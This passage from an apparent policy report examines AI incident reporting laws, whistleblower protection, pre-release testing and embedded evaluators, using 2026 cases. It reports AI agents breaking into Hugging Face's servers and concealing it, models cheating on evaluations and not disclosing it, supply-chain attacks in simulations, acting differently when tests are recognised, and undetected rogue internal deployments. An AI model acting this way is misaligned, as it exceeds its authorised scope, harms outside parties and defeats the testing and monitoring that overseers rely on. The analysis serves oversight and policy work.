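If the reporting period started at the first sighting, both states would have received a report weeks before agents ran any code on Hugging Face's servers. If it started with the June alert, New York's report would still have been due before the attack on those servers, but California's would have been due a day after it began. If it started when OpenAI understood what had happened, both states' deadlines would have fallen after the attack was over. The EU's five days would have ended on 25 July. OpenAI's public statement on 21 July came before these last three deadlines, so a company that reported to officials at the same pace could have complied without giving anybody a chance to prevent the attack.

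The starting point could be even later than 20 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first treated the case mainly as a security issue and only later understood that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies. SB 53's fourth category depends on deception, so a developer could argue that it had not discovered a critical safety incident until it understood how the model had behaved.

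An earlier report would have helped only if officials had done more with the information than OpenAI's staff did. Officials could easily have failed to read a June note saying that some agents were exchanging files on an internal service. But the note would have let an official ask whether the agents could also reach the internet, and whether the people running the evaluations knew. Some of OpenAI's staff already knew the answer to the first question, and asking the second might have got the information to the leaders who needed it.

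The early deadlines also matter only if events inside a company count as reportable incidents. Until 9 July, the known damage was confined to OpenAI's own systems. Nobody had died or been injured, so only the fourth of California's categories could apply, and OpenAI could dispute each part of it. It could argue that the agents were exploiting a flaw rather than deceiving anyone, that a hacking test is supposed to elicit hacking, or that the episode did not materially increase catastrophic risk. Officials could reply that the test asked agents to attack the software in the task, not OpenAI's infrastructure, and that the UN panel found attempts at concealment.

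Breaking into Hugging Face's servers did not clearly make the incident reportable under California's definition. The attack injured nobody, and no known estimate puts the damage near $1 billion. Whether the incident was reportable could therefore depend more on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI than on the break-in itself. Anthropic's incidents fit the definition even less well, because its models had not set out to deceive the company.

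The RAISE Act's original definition would have suited these cases better. It included a model autonomously doing something other than what a user had requested, if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The final version is much closer to California's definition. Lawmakers who want to hear about future cases like these could add a simpler category that covers any model gaining access to a system its developer had not authorised it to enter, regardless of who owns the system or whether anyone is hurt.

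A reporting deadline that starts at discovery also gives a company a reason not to look for incidents. Anthropic's January incident became known in August only because the company had gone back to search. Without that search, the deadline would never have started. Lawmakers could require developers to search their records regularly, or count the deadline from when a reasonably careful company would have found the incident.

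Lawmakers could also require more than one report on each incident. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity requires an early warning within 24 hours of an organisation becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and normally a final report a month later. The first notice can be short and partly wrong. For AI, lawmakers could require it after an easily observed event, such as a model's unauthorised use of the internet or a decision to pause an evaluation, so that the company would not first have to work out why the model behaved as it did.

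### Requests for documents

After the attack, a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several states, some acting together, began asking OpenAI for information, according to *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026). California and Alabama issued subpoenas, which are legally enforceable, and other states asked OpenAI to preserve its internal documents.

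Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues object to describing the agents as "rogue", because this directs attention to the models and away from the managers who designed and approved the tests. The objection also applies to document requests. An official who asks only for the agents' transcripts may learn in detail how they behaved, but minutes, budgets and messages between staff are more likely to explain why the evaluations ran without the monitoring that OpenAI used elsewhere, or why they resumed after 5 July. The models' behaviour still matters, because a company that punished a manager but kept training models in the same way would probably have another incident.

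Compulsory requests can also help check whether a company's public account is accurate. California's investigation led to the allegation that OpenAI had left most of its incidents out of its public disclosures. But these inquiries began after the damage had occurred. A supervisor with a standing right to documents could have asked for the records of the 27 June alert that same week, if it had known about the alert.

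### Legal protection for employees

The team that noticed the agents in May could have given that warning. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act. A developer may not punish an employee for making such a report or use a contract to prevent one.

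If an employee shows in court that their report contributed to their dismissal, the employer must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and inform officers and directors every quarter. California's special protection does not cover contractors or employees in other departments who happen to see something alarming, although more general employment laws may protect them.

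New York's general whistleblower law protects a wider group, including former employees and some contractors, when they report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The EU's protections for people who report breaches of EU law now cover breaches of the AI Act, and the European Commission's AI Office has a channel for anonymous tips.

All of these laws work best when an employee discloses a clear danger to a public authority. Safety staff often have less definite concerns, which they may most need to discuss with an outside evaluator.

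### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI said in a statement on 9 October that it had dismissed three safety researchers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni gave their own account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Balesni had earlier led the work on safety cases for scheming.

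OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company did not explain more specifically what they had done.

Korbak says OpenAI attributed the dismissal to how Korbak had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Talking to METR was part of Korbak's job. The letter says that Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring, and had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three researchers for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.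 The researchers also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. A company can have good reasons to limit what staff tell an evaluator, especially about unfixed security flaws, but it can also use a broad confidentiality policy against people whose work has become inconvenient. A supervisor with access to the policy and the messages could check whether the researchers had shared anything the policy clearly prohibited, and whether OpenAI had tolerated similar sharing by other staff.

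California's whistleblower provisions might not help even if the researchers' account is correct. SB 53 would not protect an employee who told METR about a danger, because METR is neither a public authority nor a manager. Lawmakers could add approved evaluators to the list of recipients. They could also require a developer and its evaluator to agree in writing, before an investigation starts, on what staff may share. Employees would then have a rule to follow, and the company would find it harder to invent one afterwards.

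The researchers fear that the dismissals have discouraged others at OpenAI from speaking freely. Suppose ten people know about a serious problem, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of telling the supervisor. The chance that at least one tells is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. If a colleague's dismissal halves each person's chance to 10 per cent, the chance of at least one report falls to about 65 per cent. If only three people know, it falls from about 49 to 27 per cent. These percentages are invented, but they show why a small team needs stronger protection, particularly as its members are easier to identify.

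Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies record objections before making an important decision. The supervisor would see who had objected, while the public would learn only whether anyone had challenged the decision and what happened next. They compare this with Toyota's production lines, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the line without being punished. An employee's objection recorded before a release is also evidence that the company will find hard to explain away later.

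### Too many reports or too few

A broad definition of an incident could give the supervisor too many trivial reports to review. Suppose ten developers must each report 100 alerts a week. If an official spends two hours on each alert, the work takes 2,000 hours a week, or 50 full-time staff. If developers report only the alerts that led someone to pause a run, and these make up 3 per cent of the total, two people can do the work. Under this narrower rule, OpenAI would not have had to report its 27 June alert, because the staff on call decided not to stop the evaluation. To find such cases, a supervisor could inspect a random sample of the alerts that developers had dismissed.

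Counting reports can mislead as well. Huamani and Burke report OpenAI's view that notifying an organisation about unexpected behaviour does not mean there was a security incident. OpenAI found only that its agents had used public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission websites. A developer that sends a notice about every such case may appear more dangerous than one that keeps quiet. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* treats how to sort incident information as one of California's important early decisions, but also argues that the state needs to receive enough information about serious incidents.

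Companies have strong reasons to underreport incidents. A report may lead to a lawsuit, alarm customers or delay a release, and may put an honest company at a disadvantage to a less careful rival. The UN panel points to aviation, medicine and cybersecurity as fields that have learned from incident reporting, but warns in its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), that these fields' practices may not be enough for more capable agents.

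American aviation addresses the fear of punishment by letting pilots and other aviation workers send confidential reports to NASA, which does not regulate them. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration will generally waive the penalty. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. A similar rule for AI might have encouraged OpenAI's staff to report what they saw in May, without giving the company immunity for the later attack on Hugging Face.

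Confidentiality makes companies more willing to report, and it keeps details of unfixed flaws away from attackers. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year. But Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed its incident publicly. If OpenAI had reported it only to California officials, Anthropic might have had no reason to search until the first yearly summary was published.

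The UN panel notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. A supervisor that receives a confidential report could send other developers a short warning within days, describing the kind of test and what the agents did but leaving out the flaw they used. It should also make sure that organisations find out when a model has entered their systems. SB 53 does not require a developer to tell the victim, and in July Hugging Face had to go to the police without knowing who had attacked it.

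## Testing models before release

Incident reports reach a supervisor only after something has gone wrong. Government or independent testers who examine a finished model before its release may find the problem first. American and British government teams already do this testing, but only on models that developers agree to hand over.

### The steps of a test

The tester and the developer first have to agree on access. With a customer account, the tester can see how a model behaves behind its classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests or actions. To learn what the model itself can do, the tester needs a version with the classifiers switched off. Those results also indicate what might happen if a user got round the classifiers or a thief stole the weights. The tester should also see the model's full written reasoning. Because the records may contain sensitive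 information, the agreement should settle who can read them. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Anthropic investigated an incident involving Claude Mythos 5, a few researchers at each organisation read the complete transcripts and a larger group saw redacted copies (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*).

Next the tester chooses which risks to look for, often starting with past incidents. But the developer knows about the same incidents and can train its next model not to repeat them, so testers also need scenarios the developer has never seen.

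Drawing out a model's full ability, which testers call elicitation, takes good tools, time and computing power. A model that fails in an hour with basic tools may succeed in a day with better ones. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose designers deliberately left no way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it on all 12 attempts without human help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. But nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, so the result does not show that it could break into a well-guarded company.

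A high score can also come from cheating. AISI found in July that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations by doing something prohibited or out of scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 per cent of runs, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), and models often did not disclose it afterwards. A tester who checks only whether a model reached the goal may credit it with a skill it did not use.

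The tester then compares the result with a threshold. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. In response, the company isolated the model more strictly, monitored it more closely and required an alignment evaluation before its staff could use it. A developer can respond to a worrying result by strengthening safeguards rather than cancelling the release.

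The last step is reporting the results. Readers need to know how many runs there were, what instructions the model had, which safeguards were on and who did the grading, because a percentage is easy to misread without these details.

### What CAISI and AISI do

The Commerce Department's CAISI is the main American tester. In May 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. These agreements let the government evaluate models before release and keep assessing them afterwards, according to CIO Dive. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements in 2024 and have since renegotiated the terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

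All of this is voluntary, as is the White House's framework for vetting models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). A developer that refuses to take part may face political pressure but breaks no law.

CAISI, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is also poorly equipped to do more. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it has $10 million a year and no permanent head. At Thomas's benchmark of $1 million for a good AI engineer, that budget would pay for ten engineers and nothing else. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Supporters think this could bring the centre more money and influence. Critics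 fear that officials will soften findings that embarrass the industry, and outsiders cannot tell whether this is happening without published results.

AISI has about eight times CAISI's budget. It is a research organisation within Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, not a regulator, and it depends on developers' cooperation for early access to models. It can publish its findings, and in September it released some that were unflattering to OpenAI. This suggests that relying on voluntary access has not deterred it from publishing criticism, although a company that disliked such a report could give it less access next time. The European Commission has a firmer legal basis for testing, since the AI Act allows it to evaluate general-purpose models and demand the access it needs to do so.

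### Proposals for compulsory testing

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed regulating frontier models somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Every model above a compute threshold would have to be tested for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Either a government agency or private organisations authorised and inspected by the government could do the testing. The government could block a model with unacceptable risks, subject to protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

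Amodei previously preferred transparency laws such as SB 53, but now argues the risks are clear enough for binding rules, mainly because of what Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could do in cybersecurity. Anthropic has promised substantial money to promote the proposal. The company would have to submit its own models, but so would its rivals, which is an advantage for a company that already tests heavily.

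The case for testing before release is strongest for hacking, where a tester can build a network and see whether the model gets in. It is weaker for loss of control, because testers need to know what a model will do when nobody is checking, and the model may behave more carefully when it recognises a test. A law could reasonably set a pass mark for hacking tests now, while requiring loss-of-control tests only as evidence for officials to weigh.

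Senator Mark Warner's bill for an AI Safety Board would give the board access to a model for 45 days before its release, compared with a maximum of 30 days in Hassabis's plan. A fixed period stops a company from handing over a model just before launch. It also gives testers a deadline, which may tempt them to run only the tests they already have.

### AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

AISI's September tests show how much the design of a test affects what its results mean. They grew out of an accident during cyber evaluations in July, which AISI ran with live internet access and the models' classifiers off to imitate the conditions of a human attacker. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that a review of 122 runs across seven models found 19 out-of-scope actions. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project.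 According to OpenAI, nobody had explicitly told the models what internet use was allowed, and AISI identified this as a possible cause.

AISI then built a fully simulated test, which Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. Each scenario gave the model a difficult hacking challenge on specified networks. Earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Another AI model, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, simulated the responses of every computer and person that the tested model dealt with. The researchers tested whether the model would stick to its assigned target or attack unrelated outside software projects.

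UK AISI generated 100 scenarios, set aside the ten that had most often provoked GPT-6 Astra in early tests, and ran each of the other 90 five times, for about 450 runs in all. AI judges graded the results using instructions that people had refined and checked. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Astra tried to plant malicious code in an outside project in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5, tested on a smaller set of scenarios, never did.

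Clearer instructions made the attack much less common. On the ten scenarios the researchers had set aside, Astra carried out the full attack in 26 of 50 runs. When they added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it carried out the full attack in 4 of 49. Astra also asked for permission in 82 per cent of runs on those ten scenarios. The only reply it got was an automated message telling it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44 per cent of runs it treated this as approval.

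These percentages do not predict how often Astra will attack somebody in ordinary use. The prompts used to create the scenarios were designed to make such behaviour likely, and few customers ask a model to hack anything. AISI also switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block harmful cyber activity, because it wanted to measure what the model attempts when nothing blocks it (UK AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). With the classifiers on, many of the attacks would probably have failed. However, some runs ended before Astra had finished, so a longer test might have produced a higher rate.

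Comparing the models is more informative than either percentage alone, but the comparison also depends on the test. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built its own evaluation to see whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. The two tests therefore rank the same two models in opposite orders. OpenAI's training may have worked on situations like those in its own test without carrying over to AISI's, or Astra may have treated AISI's simulation less seriously because it suspected the situation wasn't real. Either way, a supervisor with only OpenAI's result would have thought the problem was solved.

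### How many clean runs are enough

Testers can demonstrate a dangerous ability with very few runs, but showing that a model almost never does something takes far more work. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 attempts on Zero Energy. If its true success rate under those conditions were only 78 per cent, it would do this just one time in 20, so the real rate is probably higher.

The upper limit of about 3/*n* after *n* clean runs comes from the chance of seeing no failures. If a model fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, that chance is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The limit is the value of *p* at which it falls to 5 per cent:

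(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the solution is roughly *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show that a model fails less than once in 10,000 trials, a tester therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000.

A model would have to be much safer than the standard requires to pass reliably. If its true failure rate were 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, it would have only a 22 per cent chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. For a 90 per cent chance of passing, it would need a failure rate of about 1 in 285,000.

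If each trial took as long and cost as much as the fastest Zero Energy run, 30,000 trials would cost $1.5 million and need about 150 copies of the model running continuously for 45 days. A large developer could easily afford this. CAISI would have to spend 15 per cent of its annual budget to test one model for one kind of failure.

Independent trials are hard to get just by paying for more runs, however. AISI ran each scenario five times, and runs of the same scenario tend to resemble each other. If a model got through 450 such runs without a failure, the formula would put the upper limit at 0.7 per cent. But if all five runs of a scenario always ended the same way, AISI would in effect have only 90 trials, and the limit would be 3.3 per cent. A supervisor could learn a lot about those 90 scenarios from 30,000 runs of them, but little about how the model would behave in a new situation. Testers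 who want a low limit need many thousands of different situations that resemble real use.

Aviation regulators have the same difficulty. They generally expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by test flights alone would take three billion hours, so engineers rely instead on knowing how each part fails and on adding backups. AI developers do not understand the inside of a model nearly as well, so Amodei's comparison with aircraft fits the legal procedure better than the strength of the evidence.

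### When the test differs from real use

The formula does not cover conditions that the tester did not sample. For example, Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the Mythos 5 incident in simulation, adding more and more evidence that the person Mythos 5 was attacking was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. As the evidence grew, the model more often replied, when asked directly, that an attack would cause real harm and was out of scope, but it kept attacking when allowed to continue its task. Five other models also often attacked in situations where they replied, when asked, that attacking would hurt real people. A model could therefore give thousands of good answers to questions about ethics and still behave badly in the middle of a long task.

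A model that recognises tests creates a more serious problem. Suppose it recognises a fraction *r* of the tests, never fails the ones it recognises, and never mistakes real work for a test. Only *n*(1 − *r*) of the trials then give the tester any information, and the upper limit becomes 3/(*n*(1 − *r*)).

| Clean trials | Highest plausible failure rate | The same, if the model recognised nine tests in ten |
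|---|---|---|
| **300** | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| **3,000** | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| **30,000** | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

If the model recognises every test, no number of clean trials sets any limit at all. In practice the tester doesn't know *r* either.

There is now substantial evidence that current models behave better when they suspect they are being tested. Fable 5.2 cheated far less often when its prompt mentioned a benchmark. On AISI's simulated attacks, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 per cent of runs, and the later Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent. But Mythos 5 had raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2 per cent of runs, and newer Anthropic models raised it much more often. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from models getting better at guessing that they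 were being tested.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. In 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24 per cent for Sol. Astra was right, and it may have attacked more freely because it believed nobody would get hurt. Souly and colleagues still found the behaviour concerning. Astra often attacked while unsure whether its targets were real, and it sometimes cited flaws in the simulation that did not exist, once miscounting a 64-character code as 63 characters and concluding that it was fake. Mythos 5 made the same kind of mistake about a real person in July. A supervisor should count an attack in a simulation as evidence against a model even if the model knew about the simulation.

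Researchers at Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when they thought they were talking to an employee of an AI company. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they recognised the person, and newer ones no longer do. Reading a model's reasoning may therefore become a less useful way to tell whether it has recognised a tester. Government testers should hide who they are, and the developer should not give their accounts any distinguishing marks.

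Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, told Krywko that testers must find ways to sample a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. They could do this by examining records of real use, where there is no simulation to detect. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of real conversations do not help people anticipate new problems. Records and simulations complement each other, because records show how a model behaves in familiar situations and simulations can explore situations that would be too dangerous to wait for. But a new model has no records of public use before its release, so testers would have to use records from a small trial or from the company's own staff.

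AISI's experience also suggests that it is hard to make tests both realistic and safe. Live internet access made the July tests more realistic but put strangers at risk. Full simulation protected them, but Astra detected the simulation. AISI is trying to make its simulations more convincing. Its researchers have already made the simulating model check for its own mistakes, and the fuller September results came from a more realistic simulation than the results in OpenAI's published system card for Astra.

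### Whether the delay is worth it

A 45-day wait costs a developer revenue and delays customers' access to a better model. It may also hurt defenders. After the July attack, Hugging Face analysed what had happened with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, because the guardrails on American models hindered the work. Axios presents this as a story about guardrails, but it also shows that victims of an attack need capable models quickly.

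Suppose that a release is worth $10 million a day to the company and its customers, so a 45-day delay for testing costs $450 million. Suppose also that one frontier model in 20 has a fault that would lead to a disaster, and that testing catches half of these faults in time. Testing then prevents a disaster for one model in 40 on average, so the delay is worthwhile if a disaster would cost more than $18 billion. If models recognise so many tests that testers catch only a tenth of the faults, this threshold rises to $90 billion. If testers can catch half of the faults in two weeks, the threshold is only $5.6 billion.

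The inputs are invented, but the calculation shows why it is a mistake to argue about the number of days alone. For a disaster costing $1 billion, the property damage figure in California's definition of catastrophic risk, the same assumptions would justify a wait of only two and a half days. Long delays make sense only for much larger dangers that the tests have a reasonable chance of finding.

Lawmakers could make the wait less burdensome. Testers who had access during training could prepare their scenarios before the model was finished, and a few days of quick tests could decide which models need the full 45 days. Minor updates should not restart the waiting period, though someone has to judge which updates are minor. During the wait, the developer could give selected security teams access to the model so that they could fix the flaws it finds. Unless the law prohibited it, the developer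 could also keep using the model internally, though the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was itself running internally.

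## Placing outside evaluators inside the company

Someone who can only test a finished model cannot easily learn how the developer trained it, what it has done inside the company, or whether staff respond to alarms. Embedded evaluators can learn these things more easily, because they are outside assessors who work inside the company with almost as much access as an employee. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit embedded evaluators, and by the end of November both companies had made their first arrangements.

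### What a finished model can hide

Later training can hide bad behavior that a model learned earlier, so Apollo Research wants assessors to see checkpoints and training records as well as the finished model.

Other dangers arise while a company uses a model for its own work. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the evaluator METR was given access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with confidential information about how the companies used and monitored these models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the main finding was that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. How long such a group lasted would depend on the company's monitoring as much as on the model.

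Outside evaluators need access to the company to test that monitoring properly. In an exercise that METR published in March, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Testing a model could not have revealed that OpenAI's on-call staff would see the alert of 27 June and let the evaluation continue.

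### How outsiders gained more access

OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4. METR's (2025) review of Anthropic's own pilot risk report went further, drawing on internal papers, written answers and interviews with staff. For the Frontier Risk Report, companies also gave METR access to models and their full written reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved which of its secrets METR could publish. Companies could leave the exercise quietly, and METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with them had influenced some of its judgements.

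In these reviews, the companies largely decided what to hand over. An embedded evaluator can follow up on something nobody thought to mention, such as an odd log entry, and ask the engineer responsible about it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and release it, and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

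### The steps of an embedded assessment

The company and the evaluator start by agreeing on a scope. Apollo Research's work at OpenAI covers its four claims about subversion. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed, and can set its own priorities within that run. A narrow scope makes the work manageable, but an evaluator who examines only one run cannot vouch for the others.

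*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo's first stage includes access to selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, relevant training data, evaluation results, a record of how OpenAI intervened in training, and behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged. Apollo can also talk to researchers who know the background.

The amount of data an evaluator can search matters as much as permission to see it. Suppose a training run contains 10 million attempts at tasks, and the company rewarded cheating in one attempt in 1,000. An evaluator who reads 5,000 attempts chosen at random has a 99 per cent chance of seeing at least one case. If the rate is one in 100,000, the run still contains 100 cases, but the chance of seeing any of them falls to 5 per cent. The evaluator would need to read about 300,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance. A small team cannot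 read that many unaided, so it needs computing power, AI models to help with the search, and a way to check that those models do not overlook the cheating.

Evaluators also need to run their own experiments, because a company's records cover only what the company chose to measure. METR can test checkpoints from the OpenAI run and adjust its experiments as it learns more. OpenAI supplies Apollo with tools and computing power for independent tests. An evaluator who found a suspicious pattern in the training data could check whether the model behaved the same way in new situations.

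The evaluator then drafts its findings, and the company checks the draft for confidential material and may respond to criticism. METR (2026) published both its original and updated reviews of Anthropic's February risk report and explained how they differed. The update reflected changes Anthropic planned to make to the report. Publishing both versions lets readers see whether the company improved its argument or persuaded the evaluator to soften the criticism.

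### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and a workspace. Their access to internal tools is close to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026).

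OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Each organisation gets some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, depending on what the assessment needs.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Team** | Six people | Six people for four months |
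| **Access** | Close to that of Anthropic's risk-assessment team | Selected models, data, records and staff |
| **Subject** | Risk assessments, including how far AI speeds up research | Four claims about subversion |
| **What the company can withhold** | Non-public information, but it cannot veto conclusions | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
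| **What the evaluator can disclose about this** | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions affect the conclusions, and whether OpenAI refused to confirm something |
| **Publication** | First two reports in November 2026 | Two reports planned |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. Mowshowitz welcomes the four agreements and considers the partners credible, but argues that the agreements fall short of that promise. An evaluator with employee-like access can usually examine records before explaining why, while one with scoped access has to know what to ask for, and the company can decide that a particular record is not relevant.

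### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's first reports from inside Anthropic appeared on 5 November. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October, starting two months before the announcement of employee-like access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people that held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

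METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, but considered this very uncertain.

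The assessment also let outsiders compare Anthropic's public and private accounts. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

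The public statement was not false, but a reader could not have known whether it meant 1.2 or 1.97. An outside tester with unlimited use of the model could not have known either, because the figure was in a private document.

The distinction matters for the threshold Anthropic uses as an early warning that automated research may be becoming dangerous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR could only publish its disagreement, whereas a supervisor could have asked Anthropic for its calculations or required the precautions attached to the threshold.

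### What the public could not check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the reports. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about risk. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR shared its main conclusions freely and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

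There is a safety reason for this kind of secrecy. If the evidence showed how Anthropic had made its research faster, publishing it could speed up the race that the evaluators were worried about. But METR found that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might have reached a different conclusion from it, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

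In March METR (2026) tried to make such redactions easier to judge by comparing the public version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 with the original and assessing the cuts against four criteria. Readers can learn from this whether the cuts seem reasonable to someone who has seen what is missing. It would help still more if a second evaluator read the same evidence and published its own view.

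Apollo's terms at OpenAI also bar it from publishing information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo could publish this if the logs showed the gap. If there were no logs, it would need OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

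The rule prevents evaluators from publishing an accusation based on a mistaken offhand remark. It also gives the company the most control over unwritten facts, which are often the ones interviews are best at uncovering. Apollo's right to report a refusal is therefore important, though readers may not be able to tell whether OpenAI refused to confirm something trivial or something alarming.

A supervisor with legal access to company secrets would solve much of this problem. The evaluator could give the supervisor the full report while the public received the redacted one. Officials could then check whether the company had removed trade secrets or embarrassing facts, without revealing either to competitors.

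### Who pays the evaluators

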